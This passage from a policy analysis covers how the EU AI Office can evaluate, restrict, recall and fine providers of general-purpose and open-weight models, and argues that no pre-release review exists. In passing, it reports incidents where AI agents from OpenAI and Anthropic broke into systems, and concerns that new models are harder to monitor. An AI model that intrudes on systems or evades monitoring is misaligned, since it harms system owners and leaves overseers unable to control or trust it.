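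An informal test of downloaded weights wouldn't be enough for the Commission to require mitigation, which it can do only after an evaluation "in accordance with Article 92". The AI Office should therefore consult the Board before it relies on the results. Any such evaluation also comes too late to stop the first downloads, unless Article 92 allows one before release.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the scientific panel, which can prompt an evaluation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". The panel can do this if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*. An alert needs a simple majority of the members (Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025)),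 which means 31 of the 60.

The panel can warn about any general-purpose model, including an efficient open-weight model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Its members can test such a model themselves before they vote. But the AI Office can investigate systemic risks under Article 92 only if the model is in the upper tier, so the Commission might have to designate it first. The panel doesn't appear to have issued a public alert.

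### What can a recall reach?

The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists the measures that the Commission may "request" from a provider. The word is milder than the effect, because a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine. The Commission can require:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative,
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, and
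- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item in Article 93's list doesn't include Article 55, so the Commission apparently couldn't use it to make a provider carry out adversarial testing it had skipped. The Commission could instead fine the provider for the breach, evaluate the model itself and then require mitigation, or restrict the model, which Article 93 allows without an evaluation. A restriction would still have to be necessary and appropriate, and a court would probably expect good evidence.

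A restriction can cover free downloads. The Act's definition of making a model available, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes a company supplying it to people in the EU for free. The provider of an open-weight model could therefore have to delete its upload or block downloads from the EU.

A recall is supposed to go further. The Act defines the term only for AI systems, as a measure that *aims* to get the product returned, taken out of service or disabled. The provider of an open-weight model can publish a notice asking people to delete their copies, and it can write to the companies it knows are using the model. It can't disable a copy on someone else's machine, and it usually doesn't know who has one.

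The Commission also has little power over hosts, because Article 93 applies only to providers. Hugging Face would probably take down the official page if the provider asked, but the provider may have no legal way to remove copies that others uploaded. Apache 2.0, for example, grants an irrevocable copyright licence, so people who follow its terms can keep sharing the model.

The Commission might be able to reach hosts through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Under that law, a host that knows about illegal content must act quickly to remove it or risk liability. It is unclear whether requiring a provider to recall a model's weights makes them illegal content. Even if it does, the files could circulate on sites outside the EU or directly between users.

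The procedure also leaves time for more downloads. Providers have the procedural rights in a 2019 regulation on product checks, according to a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. That regulation normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an authority acts, although the authority can skip this step in urgent cases. If news of a planned restriction got out during those days, people might rush to download the model.

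A recall order could still be worth making because banks, hospitals and large cloud companies would probably stop using the model, which would reduce the harm from accidents and careless use. The order would do little against criminals, who could keep their copies.

For the same reason, the Commission's power to make a provider's commitments binding may be more useful for the provider's next model than for one it has already published. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers mitigation commitments during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. For example, a provider might commit to letting outsiders test fine-tuned versions of its next model before it publishes the weights.

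### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. It can be fined for breaching the Act, withholding or misstating information, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a measure under Article 93.

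The maximum fine is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of its annual turnover, although the fine has to be proportionate. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so its maximum would be roughly $6 billion.

The Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before imposing a fine. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

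Fines are probably the most effective of these powers against a provider that has already published dangerous weights, because they don't depend on getting the copies back. They also give the provider and its competitors a reason to be more careful. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a provider with no office, assets or sales in the EU.

Articles 92 and 101 require the Commission to adopt implementing acts that set out detailed procedures for evaluations and fines. A draft that the Commission published on 12 October 2026 instead concerns AI *systems* under its direct supervision, such as an assistant that a company builds on its own model (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The draft covers access to the evidence and the time limits for fines.

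Since the Digital Omnibus, the Commission can inspect a provider's premises when it investigates one of these systems, but Articles 91 to 93 don't give it this power for models. It could therefore inspect Meta's offices to investigate the Meta AI assistant, but not to investigate the published weights of a Muse model.

### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on 26 August, after an interview with Henna Virkkunen.

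The requests covered two subjects. On safety and security, the Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. On copyright and training data, it sent requests to developers that hadn't published the required summary or hadn't answered earlier informal questions.

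Reports differ on how many companies received each set of questions. Euractiv and Mondaq say that more than 30 companies got the questions on copyright and training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) says that the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' replies about safety and security. According to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 1 September that the requests concerned both subjects, and the Commission confirmed only a total of more than 30 recipients.

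Most of these companies probably received only the copyright and training-data questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted some developers of the most advanced models, and Mätzler writes that systemic-risk providers got additional questions about Article 55. The chairs of the Code of Practice expected only about 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties, so it would be surprising if the Commission had sent more than 30 safety questionnaires.

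It is less certain whether Chinese companies were among the recipients. Arab 48 says they were. A Commission spokesman said the requests went to companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), but on 1 September the Commission wouldn't say which countries the recipients came from. Chinese developers are the most obvious Asian candidates, though South Korean or Japanese companies would also fit.

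Open-weight developers are more likely to have received the training-data requests than the safety ones, because even providers with the open-source exemption have to publish a summary of their training data. The safety questions about theft also make less sense for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Meta and Mistral didn't immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

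### What has happened since?

The companies answered, and Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the AI Office was still analysing their replies in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

She also described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Only the Code clearly requires it, so she may have been speaking loosely. But if the AI Office takes the same view, it will probably object if Meta and other companies that haven't signed the Code rely only on their own testers.

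On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. By early December the Commission didn't appear to have announced a formal evaluation, an order under Article 93 or a fine for any general-purpose model. None of its publicly known steps concerned a particular open-weight model.

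On 2 December, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act, to ask Meta, Google and Apple about apps that create fake nude images of real people (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). The request concerned the apps' availability on the companies' services, not Meta's models.

### How does the AI Office learn of incidents?

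After Hugging Face was breached in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a company blog post", according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. But Commission officials had told CNA on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public.

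The officials were better placed to know when the reports arrived. Even by their account, the AI Office depended on the company whose agents had caused the breach. It couldn't yet compel anyone to answer questions, because its enforcement powers only began on 2 August.

In November, Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that the Commission receives incident reports but lacks an overall view, and has learned of some cases from the press. She also said it is dealing with companies that sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

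All publicly known incidents involved closed models. If someone ran agents on downloaded weights, the AI Office might not have a well-informed company to question.

Companies that build products on a model could be another source, since they have their own complaints channel (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry. With open weights, these companies can test the model thoroughly on their own machines, so their complaints could be unusually detailed, though they are less likely to hear about criminal use.

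### How many people does the AI Office have?

Published figures for the people who deal with advanced models range from about 35 to 40. They seem to count different teams at different times:

- Virkkunen said before August 2026 that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe).
- On 28 July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave the size of the unit that evaluates models as 36.
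- Two days later, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, quoted a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in total, with 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team.
- In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said that only about 35 people worked on enforcement.

The figures of 36, 38 and 40 probably all refer to the safety team and differ slightly because of recruitment or rounding. Touzet's figure could refer to either team. Enforcement against an open-weight developer would need both teams, since the safety team tests models and the compliance team presumably handles much of the legal work. Together they have 72 people, but the compliance team may work on AI systems as well as models.

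The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety team, which is unlikely, the team would have 76 people, fewer than the 100 the Code's chairs wanted.

Open weights could add to the workload, since the AI Office may have to look for dangerous altered copies itself.

### Calls for action and American pressure

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

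A second open letter, in November, asked EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow the information requests where necessary. Three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell supported it, according to Uuk. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what providers say about their compute and test results. Verification would be particularly useful for open-weight models near the threshold, because outsiders can repeat many of the tests but can't measure the training compute.

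The US government has pushed in the other direction, though mostly against the EU's digital laws in general. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a competition law for large platforms, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reported. A large AI Act fine for Meta would probably get a similar response.

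Despite this pressure, the Commission sent its first requests within about three weeks of gaining its powers. The pressure may have made it more cautious about going further, but its pace is also normal for this regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission took two years from opening its case against X to imposing a fine. The little over three months it has spent on questions and analysis here is still slow compared with how quickly people can copy a newly published model.

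## Does this amount to official review before release?

No. In a system of pre-release review, a public authority must examine a model and clear it before the developer may release it. Such a system has five parts:

1. The developer files information about the product before release.
2. The developer then has to wait.
3. A public authority examines the product.
4. The authority decides whether the developer may release it.
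5. Releasing the product without that permission is illegal.

The EU rules for systemic-risk models require filings, but the most informative one isn't due until the day of release, and the rules don't impose a waiting period. The AI Office may examine a model but doesn't have to. Unless the Commission forbids a release, which it can do in urgent cases, the provider decides whether to publish.

### How the EU approves medicines and pacemakers

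A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU applies to the European Medicines Agency. A committee of experts from the member states assesses the application for up to 210 days, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The Commission then grants or refuses the authorisation.

Pacemakers and many other products go through third-party conformity assessment. The manufacturer sends its technical file to a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has designated to check them, and can't sell the pacemaker without a certificate from the notified body. This isn't quite official review, because most notified bodies are private companies that the manufacturer chooses and pays, but they can refuse to issue the certificate.

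| Part of the system | New medicine | Pacemaker | Systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Full application with trial data | Technical file | Notification, and a Framework from signatories of the Code, with test results due at release or later |
| Waiting period | Until the Commission decides | Until the notified body decides | None |
| Examination | Always, by a public agency | Always, usually by a private body | Only if the AI Office chooses |
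| Decision | The Commission's | The notified body's | The provider's |
| Ban on release without permission | Yes | Yes | No |

The European Medicines Agency mostly examines trials that the company ran itself, so the AI Act isn't unusual in letting developers test their own products. The main difference is that a medicine's developer must convince regulators before the first sale.

The Act requires outside assessment for a few high-risk AI systems. Once the postponed rules apply, a provider whose facial recognition system doesn't follow the official technical standards will need an outside body to assess it before release. If the system is for the police, a public authority will do the assessment. The legislators therefore knew how to require official review, but they didn't require it for general-purpose models.

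The Code's external evaluators resemble notified bodies, but they can't refuse a certificate. They test the model and report what they find, but the provider may still proceed if it can justify the decision. The European Commission plans to take into account that external evaluation is still developing as a profession and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first.

### A calendar for an open release

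Suppose a signatory of the Code publishes the weights of its first systemic-risk model on day 0, a Monday, with no public holidays nearby. The table gives the latest date for each step in two cases. In the first, the provider calculates while planning the training run, 20 weeks before release, that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. In the second, it finds out only four weeks before release, because reinforcement learning took more computation than planned.

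| Step | Known 20 weeks ahead | Known 4 weeks ahead | What the AI Office has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider learns that the model will cross the threshold | Day −140 | Day −28 | Nothing |
| Provider notifies the Commission | Day −126 | Day −14 | Nothing |
| Provider confirms its Framework | Day −98 | Day −14 | Nothing |
| Provider sends the Framework to the AI Office | Day −91 | Day −7 | Nothing |
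| Provider publishes the weights | Day 0 | Day 0 | Nothing |
| Provider sends the Model Report | Day 0 | Day 0 | Nothing |
| Or it sends an interim report, then the full one | Day 0, then day 21 | Day 0, then day 21 | Consider the provider to be acting in good faith |

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice requires the provider to confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after the notification or two weeks before release, whichever comes first. The provider then has five business days to send it to the AI Office. If the provider confirms the Framework two weeks before release and takes all five days to send it, the AI Office could have it for just one week before the weights are public.

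None of these steps requires the AI Office's consent. Its opinion matters only in the last row, where the provider may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office thinks the provider is acting in good faith. Otherwise, the full report is due on day 0, but the provider still doesn't need permission to publish.

In the interim report, the provider must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, how it made that decision, and anything about the model that changes the wider risk landscape. It doesn't have to include the test results, samples of the model's output, a description of the safeguards or the evaluators' reports. The AI Office could therefore have the provider's conclusion for three weeks without the evidence for it, and by the end of that time people may have copied the weights thousands of times.

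Even a provider that meets every deadline early may tell the AI Office very little about the model itself before release. The notification contains an estimate of training compute, and the Framework describes the company's general process. A company that has released such models before may not send a new Framework, because the Office already has it. The Model Report is the first document that must describe what this particular model can do.

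The timing can be even looser if a provider first offers the model through its own servers and publishes the weights later. The first report is due when the service opens. If the provider treats publication as a change to the model, it must finish an updated report before publishing, but it has five business days after confirming the update to send it, so the weights could be public for most of a week before the Office sees the updated report.

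A provider that hasn't signed the Code has only one fixed deadline in this calendar, which is for the notification. The Commission also expects the provider to report its safety measures, but the Guidelines set no deadline for that.

### What does early notice achieve?

According to Recital 112, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, early notice helps the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of models with systemic risk and lets providers start engaging with the Office early. The recital calls this notice especially important for planned open-source releases.

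The legislators evidently understood that nobody can undo an open release, but they required only notice, and that requirement is the same for open and closed models. The recital doesn't call for the provider to wait for the AI Office to respond, and no article gives the Office extra time when a provider plans to publish the weights.

The notification may not even reveal the plan to publish the weights. The European Commission says it should cover "in particular" the compute estimate and the method behind it, and doesn't list the release strategy. The Office could ask, and a cooperative provider would probably mention it. But a question about planned publication would be easy to add to the notification, and the Office would then know which models need its attention first.

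The Commission must decide whether to accept a provider's arguments against the systemic-risk classification, but that decision doesn't affect whether the provider may release the model.

### Can the Commission evaluate a model before release?

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote in an August summary of the new powers that the Commission "can evaluate models before release". Article 92 states only that the AI Office "may conduct evaluations", and it doesn't mention when the provider releases the model.

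The claim is probably correct about what the Commission may do. Article 92 does not limit evaluations to released models. The Commission refers to requests for access "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which it says begins with the large pre-training run. Providers must also notify it of models they are still training, so the Act applies to unreleased models for some purposes.

A provider could dispute this, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company still testing a model could argue that the model isn't covered yet and that the company isn't yet its provider. The Commission could answer that the notification duty would make no sense on that reading. The Commission's argument seems better, at least once a provider has notified it of a model it intends to release,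 but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

The claim would mislead readers who took it to mean that the Commission routinely evaluates models before release. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to evaluate any model, and it doesn't stop a provider from releasing a model while an evaluation is under way.

The practical obstacles are also greater before release. The AI Office can't download unpublished weights, so it needs the provider's help. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets out the procedure. The European Commission must issue a decision that specifies the kind of access it wants and the deadline. It can ask for the weights, the machines that run the model and any access the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do.

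These powers are strong but take time to use. In the calendar's shorter case, the AI Office would have two weeks after the notification to consult the Board, obtain access and test the model. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, so the Office probably couldn't finish a thorough one before day 0.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked the Commission to provide for longer evaluations of systemic-risk models. He wrote that current industry practice falls short of what meaningful evaluation before deployment requires. The final regulation does not specify how long an evaluation should last.

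Uuk also compared the rules for outside experts the Commission may appoint with those of the medicines agency, which restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. The draft rules covered only the previous 12 months and didn't require experts to declare their interests. The final version added the declaration but kept the period at "at least" 12 months. A stricter rule might be hard to apply for now, because many people who know how to test these models have recently worked for the companies that make them.

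### Can the Commission stop a release?

Article 5(3) of the new regulation comes closest to a power to withhold permission. It lets the Commission order interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs three things:

- a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before a full investigation,
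- a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects, and
- urgency.

The power to block a release may be the Commission's most valuable power over open-weight models, because the Commission could use it before anyone downloads the model. Suppose the AI Office learns from a news report that a company will publish a very large model in ten days and has never notified the Commission. The missing notification would be a fairly clear infringement, and the Commission could order the company not to upload the weights if it could also show a serious and urgent risk.

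The Commission would find it much harder to stop a provider that has filed everything on time but judged its model's risks badly. It would need signs of an infringement before release, but the report most likely to contain them isn't due until the day of release. The AI Office could request the test results earlier, but it would have to suspect a problem or make such requests routine.

The legal basis may also be open to challenge. Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model, but the Act's articles on general-purpose models don't mention interim measures. A provider could argue that a procedural regulation can't create a new power. The Commission would presumably answer that it is only setting out how to use its existing power in urgent cases.

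The Commission can also use this power only before it opens formal proceedings that could lead to a fine. Uuk called this limit arbitrary and asked the Commission to remove it, but it remains in the final text. If the Commission opened proceedings over a model's training and then learned that the provider was about to publish the weights, it would have to rely on Article 93 instead.

Under pre-release review, a developer can't sell its product until the authority has finished. Under the AI Act, a developer can release a model without waiting for the AI Office. The Commission also has to find an infringement to block a release, whereas the developer of a medicine has to show that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks.

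### Early contact in 2026

The European Commission encourages "close informal cooperation" while providers are training their models, partly to "ensure timely market placement". Little is publicly known about how much such cooperation has happened.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's closed model Mythos, which the company offered only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. The Commission had held several meetings with Anthropic by May 2026 but hadn't obtained access to the model, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). A spokesperson said that the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed" once its powers began in August. While contact was voluntary, a developer could meet with the Commission and still decline to provide access.

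The AI Office also held informal compliance dialogues with providers before its first formal requests that August. The account on Mondaq suggests the dialogues dealt at least partly with training-data summaries. It isn't known whether they covered the safety of any unreleased model.

It is unclear whether the AI Office was among the state authorities that Mistral said would test Large 4.

The EU may become more closely involved before release. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office asked experts for advice on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models, which evaluators would presumably carry out inside the company. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Such a team could see test results weeks before a Model Report was due, but it would still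 need a legal power to delay the release.

By early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of the AI Office examining an open-weight model before its release.

### Is it self-assessment under supervision?

The legal texts are best read as leaving the provider to assess its own model and decide whether to release it, while the AI Office can ask questions, investigate and intervene. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes powers that escalate in stages, none of which involves approving a model. He considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent, because under it large platforms assess their own risks and the Commission can take action against them.

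Critics can accept this description and still doubt the supervision. Martino Lena argues that compliance depends partly on the providers' own criteria. Providers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

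Signatories of the Code must include justifications in their Frameworks and Model Reports, and keep a record of their "key decisions" in case the AI Office asks for it. But each company does this in its own terms, and the public sees at most a summary. A common format would help the Office compare two providers that reached opposite conclusions about similar models.

Supervision also requires enough staff. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, far more than the AI Office has now. If nobody has time to read a Model Report carefully, the arrangement is close to self-assessment.

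### Is it approval in practice?

A company can need a regulator's approval in practice even if the law doesn't require it. A provider that publishes a model over the AI Office's objections risks a fine and an order to withdraw the model. A cautious company with a large European business might therefore show the Office its results before release and wait until the Office seems satisfied.

Few people seem to claim that official review before release already happens, but a 2026 legal commentary on Mondaq comes fairly close. It suggests that the restricted release of Mythos may show how other developers will soon have to comply, by delaying general access until their models are "properly evaluated, monitored, and deemed safe", and predicts that this will make AI development less open. It doesn't say who would deem the models safe, but under the Code the provider would.

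The known facts give little support to the view that this amounts to official review before release. Anthropic held Mythos back for its own reasons and didn't give the Commission access, which would be unusual for a company seeking approval. There is also no public sign that Mistral waited for the AI Office before publishing the weights of Large 4. A developer with no assets in Europe has even less reason to wait.

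Informal approval could still develop if the Commission imposes a large fine or blocks a release. Such approval would have some disadvantages compared with a formal system. The AI Office would have no deadline for answering and wouldn't have to give reasons, and a provider couldn't easily challenge an official's disapproving remark in court. The public wouldn't know which models the Office had looked at. A favourable remark wouldn't prevent the Commission from acting later.

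### Is it too late to matter for open weights?

The most pessimistic view is that official scrutiny comes too late to change much. The AI Office may receive the test results on the day of release or 21 days later, and it then needs time to study them. If it finds in the sixth week that the provider never tested what the model could do after fine-tuning, it can fine the provider and order it to delete the upload, but people who have already downloaded the model will still have their copies.

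This goes further than most published criticism of the rules, but it starts from the same concern as recital 112. Özcan and colleagues object to leaving release decisions to individual developers and would probably agree with much of it.

The AI Office generally does not review models before release, but providers have obligations to meet by then. A signatory to the Code of Practice must complete its risk assessment, arrange outside testing and add safeguards before release, even if the Office is not checking. The prospect of a fine can also influence a provider before it publishes a model. A provider that plans its training run properly has to notify the Commission months before release, which gives the Office time to request early test results.

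The rules apply early enough for open weights, but they depend heavily on the provider's honesty and on the AI Office using the months before release. A modest change to the Code would help with the second problem by requiring signatories that plan to publish weights to send the full Model Report four weeks beforehand, with no option to delay it. They still wouldn't need permission to release, but the AI Office would have time to read the evidence and order interim measures if it found something seriously wrong.

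Such a waiting period would delay release by about a month, only slightly longer than the delay Mistral chose for Large 4. Imposing it on providers that haven't signed the Code would probably require a change to the Act.
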